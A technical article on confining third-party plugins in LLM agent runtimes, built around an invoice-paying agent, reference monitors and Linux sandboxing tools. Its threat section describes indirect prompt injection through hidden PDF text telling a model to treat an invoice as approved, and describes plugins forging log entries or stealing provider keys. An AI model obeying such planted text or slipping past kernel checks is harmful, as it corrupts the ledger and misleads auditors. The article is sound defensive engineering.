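# Sandboxing third-party plugins in LLM agent runtimes

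## Plugins, kernels and the three powers withheld

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file, send an email or pay a bill by itself. An agent runtime is a program that runs the model in a loop, supplies its input text (the context), and carries out the actions specified in its output. Many runtimes also accept plugins, which are code from outside developers that adds functions the runtime lacks. The person who installs a plugin has usually not read its code and may not know who wrote it. Sandboxing limits the damage a bad plugin can do by running it in a confined environment, where it can take only the actions someone has allowed in advance.

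One way to sandbox plugins is to run each one in its own process and allow it only to send requests to the kernel, a small trusted core of the runtime. Three powers belong only to the kernel: writing the runtime's records, calling language models, and changing the data that the application exists to manage.

### One turn of an agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to enter suppliers' invoices and get them paid. Invoice 4812, for 1,240.00 euros, arrives as a PDF. The runtime cannot read PDF invoices, so the company has installed a third-party plugin that extracts the supplier, the total, the due date and the bank account. A clerk asks the agent to enter the new invoice.

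Most runtimes then follow much the same steps, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The runtime assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, the conversation so far and the clerk's message, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to run a tool, in this case the plugin's invoice reader. The runtime runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The prompt now includes the supplier and the total, and the model requests a second tool, which enters a payable in the ledger. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool request, here with a message telling the clerk that invoice 4812 is in the ledger.

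Bolin notes that a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. The prompt for the next turn includes the messages and tool calls from earlier turns, so whatever the plugin returned about invoice 4812 stays in the model's context after the plugin has finished, at least until the runtime shortens the history.

The runtime also has to record what happened. OpenClaw is an open-source runtime that connects to many chat services, and its *Agent loop* documentation lists persistence as the last stage of a run, after intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution and streaming.

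### Plugins, tools, skills and subagents

The kernel is the only part of the runtime that can write records, call models or change the application's data. It is separate from the operating system's kernel, which runs the whole runtime as an ordinary program. A plugin is untrusted third-party code. Three other things have similar names, and a process sandbox works better on some of them than on others.

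A tool is a function that the model can request by name, with typed parameters. OpenClaw's *Overview* distinguishes tools from plugins, which can add tools, chat channels, model providers or hooks (code that runs at set points in the loop). When a plugin adds a tool, it supplies the code that carries out the tool's function. A sandbox can confine that code only if the code runs inside it. According to Bolin, the sandbox that Codex describes to its model covers only the built-in shell tool. Tools from MCP servers, which are separate programs that offer tools over the Model Context Protocol, have to enforce their own limits.

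A skill consists mostly of written instructions. In Agent Skills, an open format that Anthropic originally developed, a skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md. The agent loads the skill's name and description at startup and reads the full instructions into its context when a task matches. A sandbox can confine any scripts in the folder, but not the instructions, because they take effect when the model reads them and never run as a process. Only checks on what the model's requests can do will limit the effect of bad instructions.

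A subagent is another run of the model loop that handles part of a task for the main agent. *ADR-0008* (2026), a design document for the self-hosted agent runtime kaged, states that "Plugins are not subagents." Subagents do work for the model inside a project session, while plugins provide functions to the runtime, and the two have different trust boundaries and lifecycles. kaged sandboxes both. A subagent's sandbox confines the commands it runs and the files it touches, but does not control its judgement or what it reports to the main agent.

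### Records, model calls and domain state

A record is an entry in the runtime's authoritative history, which auditors read and the runtime uses for replay and crash recovery. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime whose log holds one numbered, timestamped entry per fact: the opening instructions, each message, each tool call and its result, and each change of permission or budget. Only the runtime can write to this log. *Agentao* (2026), another runtime design, also calls for records of proposed actions, permission decisions and errors. A plugin's debug output is not itself a record. A record may quote it, but only as evidence that the plugin printed those words.

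A plugin that could write records could forge an approval for invoice 4812 or remove the trace of a second payment. This would mislead auditors, and in a runtime like L3M, which works out its next step from the log, a forged entry would also act as an instruction. *MAS-Lab* (2026), a framework for multi-agent systems, records refused tool calls explicitly in the trace so that nobody has to infer a refusal from a gap. If plugins could delete entries, readers could not tell what a gap meant. OpenClaw already gives plugins a hook that transforms tool results before they reach the saved transcript. The hook is presumably useful for trimming or redaction, but it also lets a plugin falsify the history.

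A model call is a request to a language model, along with the prompt, the credentials that authenticate it and the cost it incurs. The invoice reader may need one to interpret a smudged scan, for instance. But if the plugin holds the company's access key, it can spend on the company's account without the spending counting against any budget. It can also send any data it has read to a provider of its choosing, and an accounts-payable prompt is likely to contain suppliers' bank details. A copied key keeps working outside the runtime until someone revokes it. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), which describes a runtime built around explicit permissions, lists model calls, provider credentials and finite budgets among the assets to protect. A plugin can still use a model without holding the key. According to Nous Research's *Plugin LLM Access*, the runtime in the company's Hermes agent makes the call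 on the plugin's behalf without exposing any credentials to it.

Domain state is the data the application exists to manage. For the accounts-payable agent, this is the supplier list, the ledger and the status of every payment. The plugin's cache of scanned pages is private working data rather than domain state, and the plugin can overwrite it freely. A change to domain state is dangerous if it hasn't been checked against the company's rules. The company may require a second person's approval before anyone changes a supplier's bank account, and may forbid entering the same invoice twice. A plugin with its own database connection bypasses both rules, and the rows it writes can look normal.

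*PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows the alternative in a system where several LLM agents work on shared data. Each agent submits a proposal, a structured request for a change. A kernel applies it to a temporary copy of the data and checks its format, the sender's permission, the validity of the resulting data and any further rules of the task. The kernel commits the change to the real state only if it passes these checks. A rejected proposal goes into the log and alters nothing else.

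### Why "directly" carries the weight

Plugins may affect records, model calls and domain state only indirectly. A plugin that could not affect them at all would be useless. The company installed the invoice reader so that 1,240.00 euros would end up in the ledger, and the plugin's output routinely goes into the records and later prompts.

A plugin has direct access if it can cause an effect without a decision by the kernel. Under mediation, by contrast, the plugin makes a request, and the kernel checks it before anything happens. The kernel checks whether the plugin has the capability for that request. A capability is a revocable permission to make one kind of request on one kind of object. For example, the invoice reader might have a capability to propose new payables but none to propose changes to bank accounts.

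Several designs from 2026 apply the same separation to the agent itself. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026), the agent cannot call a target system. A connector holds the credentials and must get a current allowance from the runtime before each consequential action. The runtime returns allow, hold, escalate or deny. *MAS-Lab* puts tool calls, model calls and access to state through one sequence: open the interaction, apply policy, record the decision, execute if policy allows, record the result, close.

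At the decision step, Zhang's Agent libOS admits an operation only if the requesting process is live, a capability covers the request, the request falls within the limits of the current task, a policy or a person approves it, budget remains, and the operation goes through a defined primitive. A person's approval therefore cannot make up for a missing capability. Hostile text can change what an agent asks for but not what it may do, a principle that Eisenach and colleagues state in nearly the same terms.

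A mediated plugin can still be wrong. If it wrongly reports 1,420.00 euros for invoice 4812, the proposal is well-formed and within its permissions, and the kernel will reject it only if it has something to compare the figure with. Zhang and colleagues concede that PatchBoard has the same limitation, since valid structure cannot guarantee factual correctness.

### Four ways a plugin goes wrong

A plugin's author may be malicious. An invoice reader could seem to work flawlessly for months while swapping the bank account on one invoice in fifty. Attackers have already planted malicious skills in public marketplaces. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for an operating system for agents, lists unverifiable third-party skills and plugins among the gaps in today's agent software.

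An honest author's plugin can also have a bug. The total of invoice 4812 would be 1.240,00 in the notation many European invoices use, and a parser that expects English notation may well read it as €1.24.

An update can also make a safe plugin malicious. The company may review version 1 and find nothing wrong, only for someone to take over the author's account later and ship a harmful version 2. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, pointed out that manufacturers maintained the software of nearly all systems then in use, so nobody could certify that an update had not introduced a "trap door", a hidden way around the controls.

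Finally, hostile input can steer a plugin even if no version of its code is malicious. The PDF comes from outside the company. It may exploit a flaw in the parser to take over the plugin's process, or it may contain white text on a white page with instructions for any model that reads it to treat the invoice as approved. Planting instructions this way is called indirect prompt injection.

Reading a plugin's code before installation helps against a malicious author and perhaps against bugs, but it does little about a malicious update or PDF that arrives later. The kernel often cannot distinguish these four threats, because it receives only a request that should not succeed, so it has to be designed for the worst of them. An attacker looks for gaps in the defences that a bug would hit only by chance. In *Volume 2* of the same study (1972), Anderson observed that the systems of the day gave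 limited protection against accidental violations and virtually none against deliberate ones.

### The reference monitor

Anderson's study also set the standard by which people still judge such boundaries. The Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. The study's panel proposed building on the idea of a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson pictured the list as a matrix, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might access, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. For the accounts-payable agent, the cell in the invoice reader's row and the ledger's column would contain "propose".

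Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must always be invoked. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a checker that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

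The study then applied these requirements to a real system, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but it suspended that check while most of the operating system ran, including when the operating system was acting for a user. So the check was not always invoked. If GCOS III itself is counted as the checker, then the checker had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Nor was the system safe from tampering, since several teams had already broken in.

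The same questions apply to plugins with little change. "Always invoked" means that the plugin's process has no network route to a model provider, no database password and no writable copy of the log. A single access key left in an environment variable violates this requirement. "Tamper-proof" means that the plugin cannot alter the kernel's code, memory or policy, which is hard to ensure in a runtime such as OpenClaw, where native plugins are ["loaded in-process"]. Zou and colleagues add that many current defences are optional hooks. A hook may inspect the parameters of a tool call, but it cannot control a child process that the tool then starts.

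"Small enough" is the hardest of the three to meet. It applies to the trusted computing base, which is all the code that must be correct for the boundary to hold. Keeping the PDF parser out of the kernel shrinks that base, but the base always includes more than the kernel. Zhang also counts the Python interpreter, the storage backend, the host operating system and even the human who approves requests. Today, people can usually verify only individual checks. For example, L3M is written in Lean, a language that supports computer-checked proofs about programs, and Eisenach and colleagues proved that its file tools cannot name a path leading out of the agent's permitted folders. The proof covers only the text of the path, so symbolic links, which can make an innocent-looking path lead somewhere else, still need a check while the program runs.

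## Choosing whether a plugin runs inside or outside the runtime's process

A runtime can load a plugin's code into its own process, as a program loads a library, or start the plugin as a separate process and exchange messages with it. Loading the code in-process is simpler to write and faster to call, but it also gives the plugin the three powers that only the kernel is supposed to have.

### What code in the same process can reach

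A process is the unit that the operating system protects. It has its own memory, open files, network connections and environment variables, and it runs under the identity of the user who started it. When the process tries to open a file or a connection, the operating system checks the request against that identity, but it cannot distinguish between requests from different modules inside the process.

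Suppose the accounts-payable runtime is a JavaScript program that imports the invoice reader as a module.

1. The import itself runs the plugin's code. Statements at the top of the module execute before the plugin has registered a tool, so the kernel has had nothing to check yet.
2. The plugin shares memory with the kernel. If the permission check is a method on an object that both can reach, the plugin can replace it with a method that always returns "allow".
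3. The kernel has already opened the ledger's database. Operating systems generally check permissions when a program opens a file, not at every later write, and a database server asks for its password once per connection. The plugin can patch the database library that it shares with the kernel and slip in a row of its own the next time the kernel runs a query.
4. The key for the model provider is in an environment variable or somewhere in memory. The plugin can read it and send it anywhere the process can connect to.

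A malicious plugin inside the runtime's process can bypass the kernel's checks without exploiting a flaw in the runtime, because it doesn't have to call them. Grida's *Execution authority*, a design document for programs that host agents, states, "Logical labels inside one process are not isolation." A benign plugin can also crash the whole runtime, for example when a parser runs out of memory on a huge scan.

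WebAssembly is a partial exception. It can confine a module inside a shared process, because the module can call only the functions its host supplies. Ordinary JavaScript and Python modules have no such limit.

### OpenClaw's trusted plugins

OpenClaw loads native plugins into its central process, the gateway. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the gateway maintains connections to WhatsApp, Slack and other chat services, routes messages into sessions and handles authentication. The same system also contains the agent runtime and stored transcripts that persist across sessions.

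Before loading a plugin, OpenClaw reads its manifest and decides whether to enable it. It then imports the module and calls a `register` function, with which the plugin adds tools, hooks, network handlers or background services to a central registry. The registry does some checking, and can refuse a second plugin that claims the same model provider, for instance. That catches mistakes, but by then the plugin's code is already running. (What OpenClaw calls a capability is a kind of function that a plugin supplies, such as speech or web search. It is not a permission.)

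OpenClaw's *Plugin internals* currently states that native plugins have no sandbox and the same process-level trust as core code, and that a malicious one is equivalent to arbitrary code execution inside OpenClaw. OpenClaw considers its other plugin format, the compatible bundle, safer by default because it treats bundles as content, mostly skills, and does not import runtime code from them.

An advisory of 3 March 2026 covered `runCommandWithTimeout`, a helper function that plugins use to run commands on the host. GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026) classifies the issue as a medium-severity command injection, fixed in version 2026.2.19. But *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, argues that the helper crosses no additional sandbox boundary, because plugins already have the operating-system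 privileges of the OpenClaw process. This is correct, since a plugin could start the same command through the standard library without the helper.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25454* recommends installing only trusted plugins and pinning their names in an allowlist. It also mentions a new note in OpenClaw's security policy that the helpers are not a sandbox boundary, so upgrading does not confine a plugin. The revised policy, in OpenClaw's *docs(security): clarify trusted plugin boundary*, treats plugins as part of the gateway's trusted computing base. Under this policy, a security report must demonstrate a way to bypass a boundary, such as loading a plugin despite the allowlist. Malicious behaviour by a plugin that the user installed does not qualify.

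With this design, the only safeguard left is the choice of what to load, and in at least one case it failed. According to OSV's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.4.10* (2026), earlier versions could choose a plugin from the workspace (the folder the agent works in) over the bundled chat plugin it imitated. An attacker who could put files in that folder could get code into the setup process. Under OpenClaw's current rule, a workspace plugin does not displace a bundled one merely because its name is on the allowlist. The allowlist still matches only names and does not verify where the code came from.

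OpenClaw has also moved functions from its core into plugins, which it describes as a smaller attack surface and a clearer trust boundary. That holds for functions a user never installs, but a plugin that loads is as much a part of the trusted computing base as the core code it replaced.

Running plugins inside the runtime's process is a defensible tradeoff for one person using a few well-chosen plugins on their own computer, and OpenClaw documents it plainly. But a company that installs an unknown developer's invoice reader this way is trusting that developer with its ledger.

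### Where four other runtimes put their checks

Zou and colleagues compared four runtimes by where each one enforces its rules. These runtimes host whole agents as well as tools and plugins, but the same question applies to plugin sandboxing, namely whether the controlled code shares a process with the code that controls it.

AIOS runs as a local web server and offers agents an interface modelled on system calls. Agents that users submit to the server run in threads of its own process, so they can bypass the interface and use the objects behind it directly. The server does not authenticate agents that connect from outside. SmythOS's open-source runtime is a library inside the host application. It applies access rules through wrappers around the functions that reach storage and other services, so any code that obtains the underlying object can bypass the rules. Letta, a standalone server that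 manages agents' memory, offers a sandbox for tools but by default runs them in its own process without isolation.

OpenFang is the best of the four. A single Rust program hosts the agents, and every message to a hosted agent goes through quota checks, capability filtering and audit logging. Modules can run as WebAssembly with limits on instructions and time. But an agent that connects from outside makes its own model calls and runs its own tools, which OpenFang cannot check.

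Zou and colleagues are proposing a rival design, AgentKernel, which is the only entry in the comparison they rate "Mandatory, non-bypassable" without qualification. They describe the ratings as their own qualitative judgements, based on public documentation and code as of May 2026. The structural facts, such as whether AIOS runs agents in its own threads, are more useful than the ratings because anyone can check them in the source code.

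If AgentKernel ran as an embedded library, a compromised agent could alter its policy or skip its checks unless something else kept the two apart. The AgentKernel paper criticizes Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit for this same weakness, because the toolkit's policy engine shares a process with the agent. This makes it hard to accept the paper's claim that AgentKernel's guarantee is the same whether it runs as an embedded library, a gateway or a separate helper process, as long as agents have no other route to models, tools and storage.

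### How kaged chose between five transports

On 21 May 2026, kaged's developers decided how plugins would connect to its daemon, the long-running process that does the kernel's work. They wanted to support plugins written in any programming language, let operators read the traffic, and keep the daemon running if a plugin crashed.

An in-process TypeScript module would have had end-to-end type checking and the lowest call overhead. kaged rejected it because it removes the trust boundary between the plugin and the daemon. A bug in a plugin can crash the daemon, and a plugin can bypass any sandbox with one call to the standard function for starting programs. This option would also require every plugin author to use TypeScript.

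The chosen design runs the plugin as a subprocess that exchanges JSON-RPC messages with the daemon over standard input and output. A JSON-RPC request is a JSON object with a method name, parameters and an ID number, and the reply carries the same number. The daemon writes one request per line to the plugin's input and reads replies from its output. An author can write a simple plugin in a few lines of shell script, and an operator can save the stream to a file and replay it. If the plugin crashes, the daemon detects the end of the stream, logs the event and restarts the plugin after a delay.

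gRPC, a remote-call system with binary messages and strict schemas, would have isolated plugins equally well and handled streaming better. kaged turned it down because reading the traffic takes special tools and a copy of the schema, and left it open as a later addition for plugins that need the throughput.

An HTTP server in each plugin is familiar to most programmers and easy to test, but the daemon would have to track a port for every plugin and either manage encryption or trust everything on the local machine. A plugin that must accept network connections is also harder to cut off from the network. Other programs on the machine can also try to connect to a local port, whereas a pipe normally connects only the two processes that hold its ends.

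WebAssembly components have a strong sandbox, as kaged acknowledged, but it objected that tooling for Python and shell was weak, the permission model was still settling, and the first plugins would likely be shell scripts that needed a complete rewrite. Other projects may reasonably decide differently, because a runtime that does not have to accept existing shell scripts loses much less by requiring WebAssembly. ZeroClaw's *WASM Plugin Runtime Design (Capability-Segmented, WASI Preview 2)* (2026) proposes adding a WebAssembly runtime for hook, tool and provider plugins to an agent runtime whose extension points were all in-process.

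Of the five options, only the in-process module fails to isolate the plugin. The other four differ mostly in convenience, language support and speed, so a team can switch between them later without changing the trust boundary.

When a plugin runs in a subprocess, every call crosses a process boundary and both sides have to parse JSON. This overhead hardly matters for the invoice reader, because the runtime calls it once per invoice and reading a PDF takes far longer than passing a message. It would matter for a plugin that inspects every fragment of text as the model streams it. Large files are more likely to cause trouble. kaged's *Spec* caps a message at 4 MiB, and binary data must be sent as base64 text, which makes it a third larger. A scan of more than about 3 MiB therefore needs another route, such as read access to one folder.

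Runtime designers also have to decide how many processes each plugin gets. In kaged, all projects that activate the same plugin share one process, and the daemon attaches the project's identifier to each request so that the plugin can keep them apart. If an accounting firm set up two clients as separate projects using the same plugin, both clients' invoices would pass through the same memory, and only the plugin's code would keep them separate. Running a separate process for each client uses some more memory but avoids relying on the plugin to keep their data apart.

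### kaged's exception for system plugins

The May decision ruled out a trusted tier, so even kaged's own plugins were to run in the sandbox. Four days later, on 25 May, an amendment introduced "system plugins", which are TypeScript packages that the daemon imports at startup and runs in its own process, with no sandbox, manifest or list of permissions.

kaged's argument is that some extensions need the daemon's internals. Examples are the issuing of login cookies, startup and shutdown, and the handling of individual connections. Offering these over JSON-RPC would require a new internal event system and would send security-critical login data to a sandboxed process anyway. Besides, the operator who installs a system plugin is the same person who runs the daemon. The amendment limits the exception by letting only the operator install system plugins, so a shared project cannot bring one along.

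This argument has some merit, since no sandbox can stop a plugin that issues login cookies from issuing a bad one. The point about the operator is weaker. The operator may be trustworthy, but the danger comes from whoever wrote the package and its dependencies. Running the daemon means trusting kaged's developers, and each system plugin adds more people to trust.

kaged's first system plugin, `webhook-notify`, is also an odd advertisement for the tier. In about thirty lines, it sends the daemon's launch address to a web address that the operator has configured. It needs one string and one network destination, which an ordinary sandboxed plugin could receive in a single notification. Running in-process, it can reach everything else in the daemon as well.

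The amendment defers a permission model for system plugins that might let a plugin hook login events but not storage events. Such a model could restrict which events a plugin registers for, but not what its code does, because the plugin shares the runtime's process.

Running a plugin inside the runtime's process is reasonable if the runtime's maintainers would be willing to merge its code into the kernel. They should review it to the same standard as kernel code and count it in the trusted computing base. A plugin from an unknown author should run outside the process, even when that is awkward.

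### Why a separate process is not enough

Suppose the company now starts the invoice reader as a separate process and does nothing else. The new process runs under the same user account as the runtime. It also inherits the runtime's environment variables, including any access keys, unless the runtime prevents this.

The plugin can no longer patch the kernel's objects or borrow its database connection, but it can still reach the ledger in other ways. If the ledger is an SQLite database, the operating system lets the plugin open the file by its path, because the file belongs to the same user. The plugin can then insert a payable without the kernel authorizing or recording it. If the ledger is on a database server, the plugin can look for the password in the runtime's configuration file. It may also be able to edit the log, or change the runtime's program files so that the next start runs the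 attacker's code. Clearing the environment variables blocks only one route. Grida notes that code under the same user account may still reach credentials in that user's files and other processes.

Plugins written in ordinary languages need a separate process, but that alone is not enough. A separate process protects the memory of the runtime's kernel, contains crashes and lets the operating system apply separate rules to the plugin. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) describes how the work is divided between the two kernels. The operating system's kernel manages processes, files and sockets, but has no information about a connection's purpose. It can stop the invoice reader from opening the ledger file, but only the runtime's kernel can detect that invoice 4812 is already in the ledger. The operating system's part requires namespaces, which limit what a process can see, and system-call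 filters, which limit what it can request.

kaged's design includes this second step. The daemon is to translate each plugin's manifest into a set of restrictions and start the plugin under bubblewrap, a Linux sandboxing tool. Plugins stay in the sandbox even if the operator switches it off for subagents. But the specification, last amended on 27 May 2026, listed the message transport and process supervision as built and the translation of manifests into sandbox rules as pending.

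kaged's *Status*, an undated page, still has that translation under "up next", along with the bubblewrap integration itself. The page appears to be the later of the two, since it counts 322 passing tests for the plugin host where the specification had 171. It also lists the plugin system as completed, which a hurried reader could take to include the sandbox.

Until that work is finished, a line in a kaged manifest that denies network access presumably has no effect. The daemon compares the permissions that a plugin reports using at startup with those in its manifest, and kills the plugin if it reports too many, but a malicious plugin can report fewer than it uses. The first version of the sandbox will also cover only Linux, according to the sandbox chapter of kaged's *Spec*.

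A runtime should refuse to start a plugin that it cannot confine on the current machine. Grida requires this for restricted execution and allows an unconfined mode only as an explicit, visible choice, never as an automatic fallback when the sandbox is missing.

### Which plugins belong where

Who wrote the plugin and what it needs are enough to decide most cases. How often the runtime calls a plugin matters only if the plugin handles very many small requests. In this table, a "confined process" is one running under operating system restrictions.

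| Who wrote the plugin | What it needs | How often the runtime calls it | Where it should run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger | Files from outsiders, such as PDF invoices | Once per document | Its own confined process, with messages over pipes |
| A stranger | One web service, such as exchange rates | A few times an hour | Its own confined process, with access to that destination only |
| A stranger | Short pieces of text and nothing else | Many times a second | A WebAssembly module if the language allows it; otherwise a confined process that takes requests in batches |
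| A colleague in the company | Ledger data | Several times a day | Its own confined process, with every change going to the kernel as a proposal |
| A stranger | Login events or other internals of the runtime | At any rate | Nowhere as it stands; the maintainers can offer a narrower event, or review the code and adopt it into the kernel |
| The runtime's maintainers | Login events or other internals of the runtime | At any rate | The runtime's own process, as part of the kernel |

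## Confining the plugin process with the operating system

A plugin in its own process cannot alter the kernel's memory, but it can still use anything the operating system gives a new process or lets it open later. Confinement means blocking that access. No single Linux mechanism blocks all of it, so working sandboxes combine several.

### What a new process can reach

If the runtime starts the invoice reader with no restrictions, the plugin can reach the following resources, most of which expose one of the three powers reserved for the kernel.

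| What the plugin has | Example | Power exposed |
|---|---|---|
| User identity | The runtime's own account, which owns the runtime's files | All three |
| Files | The ledger's database file, the log, a configuration file with the model provider's key | Domain state, records, model calls |
| Environment variables | The provider's key, the database password | Model calls, domain state |
| Open file descriptors | A log or database that the runtime opened earlier | Records, domain state |
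| Local sockets and ports | A database server or a model server on the same machine | Domain state, model calls |
| Network | The model provider, or any server willing to receive bank details | Model calls |
| Other processes | The runtime's memory, through the interface that debuggers use | All three |
| CPU, memory and disk | A full disk, on which the kernel cannot extend the log | Records |

A plugin that fills the disk writes no records itself, but it stops the kernel from writing them.

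File descriptors are easy to overlook. A descriptor is a number that a process uses to refer to something it has open, and a child process can inherit its parent's descriptors. The file restrictions in Landlock, a Linux sandboxing feature, do not apply to files opened before the sandbox took effect (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). If the runtime passes the plugin a log already open for writing, the plugin can write to it regardless of the file rules.

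### Separate user accounts

The oldest remedy is to run each plugin under its own user account. Ordinary permissions then keep the plugin out of the runtime's private files, and the plugin can no longer signal the runtime or read its memory.

Ductile's *ADR* (2026), a design record for a gateway that runs plugins, describes what happened when its developers moved plugins to new operating-system accounts. Plugins had been inheriting the gateway's environment, home directory and working directory. The home and working directories still pointed to the gateway's private folder, which the new accounts could not access, so any plugin that tried to save a file or use a cache there failed.

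Ductile now gives each plugin one private folder as its home, cache and working directory, though all plugins still share `/tmp`. The parent folders have mode 0711, so a plugin can pass through them to its own folder but cannot list them. Each plugin's folder has mode 0700, which keeps other plugins out. The database and secrets vault have mode 0600, so only the gateway can open them, and Ductile delivers secrets to plugins only over standard input. The developers rejected a shared cache of downloaded libraries because a compromised plugin could plant code there for a more trusted plugin to run.

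Running a plugin under a separate account does not restrict its network access or stop it from reading the many files open to every user. The plugin may also be able to start programs such as `sudo`, which run with their owner's rights no matter who starts them. Any plugin sandbox should set the Linux flag `no_new_privs`, which prevents a process and its descendants from gaining rights this way.

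### Namespaces, system-call filters and Landlock

A namespace gives a process its own view of one kind of resource, such as the file tree, the list of processes or the network. If the invoice reader's file tree leaves out the ledger, the plugin has no path to it. An empty network namespace has no connection to the outside. bubblewrap, which kaged plans to use, creates these views without administrator rights.

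How well bubblewrap confines a plugin depends on the options the caller chooses. Its README describes it as a tool for constructing sandboxes, with no security policy of its own, so a command that mounts the whole home directory protects very little. Salaün writes that namespaces were not designed for access control and that their complexity can itself cause security problems. According to Debian's notes on the bubblewrap package, forbidding ordinary users to create user namespaces makes some attacks on the kernel harder, but bubblewrap relies on those namespaces. The newest version of Landlock offers a way round this tradeoff, because it can stop a process from acquiring more namespaces after bubblewrap has set up the first ones.

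seccomp filters system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system's kernel. A filter can forbid whole classes of request, such as creating network sockets or attaching to another process as a debugger. It sees the numbers passed with a call but cannot follow a pointer into the program's memory. File paths and network addresses sit behind pointers, so a plain filter cannot allow one folder or one server and refuse the rest.

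Landlock covers part of that gap. Without administrator rights, a process can use it to give up access to everything except certain folders and ports, and neither the process nor its children can undo the restriction. But Landlock can only limit which ports the process uses, not which servers it contacts. It also cannot restrict some file operations, including `chmod`, which changes permissions. A plugin running under the runtime's own account could therefore make the ledger unreadable to the runtime, even if Landlock blocked all of the plugin's reads and writes. Running the plugin under a separate account prevents this, because only a file's owner or an administrator can change its permissions.

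Many database servers accept connections through a local socket that appears as a file. Landlock could not restrict connections to such sockets until version 9 of its interface. Version 6 covers only abstract sockets, which have no file. On older systems, file permissions or a namespace that omits the socket must block these connections instead.

*Secure Extensibility for System State Extraction via Plugin Sandboxing* (Suneja and Isci, 2019) describes a sandbox built at IBM that combines most of these mechanisms to confine plugins that monitor other programs. The sandbox also blocked connections to the local machine, because services that accept only local traffic are often poorly defended. This broke some legitimate plugins, such as those that read a web server's local status page.

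They then ran real exploits as plugins. The sandbox contained every exploit within its threat model, including fork bombs, injected code and backdoors. That model excluded attacks on the operating system's kernel, databases with weak passwords behind a local socket, and plugins that report false data. One kernel exploit, Dirty Cow, gave the plugin enough extra rights to kill processes in the program it was monitoring. The plugin still could not change that program's files or send its secrets out, because the file tree was read-only and the network was closed. This is good evidence for layering, though the tests date from 2019 and some of the exploits were already years old.

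### Limits on memory, processes and disk

On Linux, resource limits cap what one process can use, and control groups (cgroups) cap what a group of processes can use in total. LocalGPT, an agent runtime that sandboxes the model's shell commands, sets limits by default. Its *Shell Sandbox* lists limits of 120 seconds of running time, 1 MB of output, 50 MB per file and 64 processes.

The plugin's scratch folder needs a quota on its total size, or it needs to be on a different disk partition from the log. A size limit per file does not protect the disk, because a plugin can write a thousand files of 50 MB each.

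### gVisor, microVMs and WebAssembly

With all the mechanisms described so far, the plugin still sends its system calls to the same kernel as everything else on the machine. One exploitable flaw in that kernel can defeat all of these mechanisms at once.

gVisor puts another program in between, which handles the plugin's system calls itself and so exposes much less of the real operating system's kernel. This costs some speed and compatibility. A microVM, such as Amazon's Firecracker, goes further and gives the plugin a small virtual machine with its own copy of an operating system. To reach the host, an attacker then has to break the virtualisation layer as well.

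The consultancy nilenso chose gVisor for Megasthenes, its toolkit for agents that study code repositories. It found plain Docker too weak and microVMs too heavy to operate. nilenso's *Sandboxing Megasthenes* describes four layers: checks on each request, seccomp, bubblewrap, and a container running under gVisor. The network stays open while the worker downloads a repository and closes before any tool runs. The four layers don't include CPU and memory limits, which the operator has to add.

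A WebAssembly module starts with no access beyond the functions that its host supplies. WASI, the standard set of such functions, can give it access to files and network connections. Seal's *Agent runtime* describes an agent loop that imports none of WASI, only Seal's own functions for model calls, tools, storage and messages to the user. The host checks tool requests against a manifest. Seal currently confines only its own agent loop this way and plans to do the same for third-party tool servers later.

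A WebAssembly module's confinement still depends on which functions the host gives it. If the invoice reader received a function that can read any file, it could read the ledger. The WebAssembly engine also becomes part of the trusted computing base, and programs that the host starts for the module run outside the module's sandbox. Seal confines those programs with a second sandbox, provided by the operating system.

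### macOS and Windows

On macOS, most agent tools use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox, through the `sandbox-exec` command. LocalGPT labels its Seatbelt support experimental and notes that Apple has deprecated the interface, although it still works.

Windows offers AppContainer, which restricts a program's access to files and the network. AGNTCY's *SHADI Sandbox (MVP)* combines it with access-control lists and with Job Objects, which end a program's child processes when the parent ends. LocalGPT's Windows support is only planned. A company that wants to run third-party plugins on either system may do better to use a Linux virtual machine.

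### Sandlock, and what confinement costs

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox for agents' commands and plugins that needs neither administrator rights nor containers. The Linux kernel uses Landlock and seccomp to enforce fixed rules, such as which folders the plugin may read. When a decision depends on runtime information, such as a connection's destination, seccomp pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor, a small trusted program outside the sandbox.

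Suppose a plugin may contact only an exchange-rate service.

1. The plugin asks to open a connection, and seccomp holds the call.
2. The supervisor copies the destination address out of the plugin's memory, once.
3. It compares the copy with the allowed addresses, which it looked up when the sandbox started.
4. If the address is allowed, the supervisor makes the connection itself, using its own copy and a duplicate of the plugin's socket. The plugin's original call never runs.

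The last step prevents a race. If the supervisor approved the original call, the kernel would read the address from the plugin's memory again, and another thread in the plugin could have changed it in between. Looking up addresses only at the start also stops an attacker from redirecting an approved name later, though a plugin that runs for weeks may lose access to its service if the address legitimately changes.

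At start-up, the new process sets `no_new_privs`, applies Landlock and then seccomp, and waits until the supervisor is ready. It then closes every file descriptor except standard input, output and error. It loads the plugin last, so none of the plugin's code runs unconfined.

Wang and Zheng tested ten basic cases, such as reading a file outside the allowed folders or exceeding the process limit, and all ten came out as the policy required. These tests confirm that the rules take effect, but not that they would hold against someone trying to break out.

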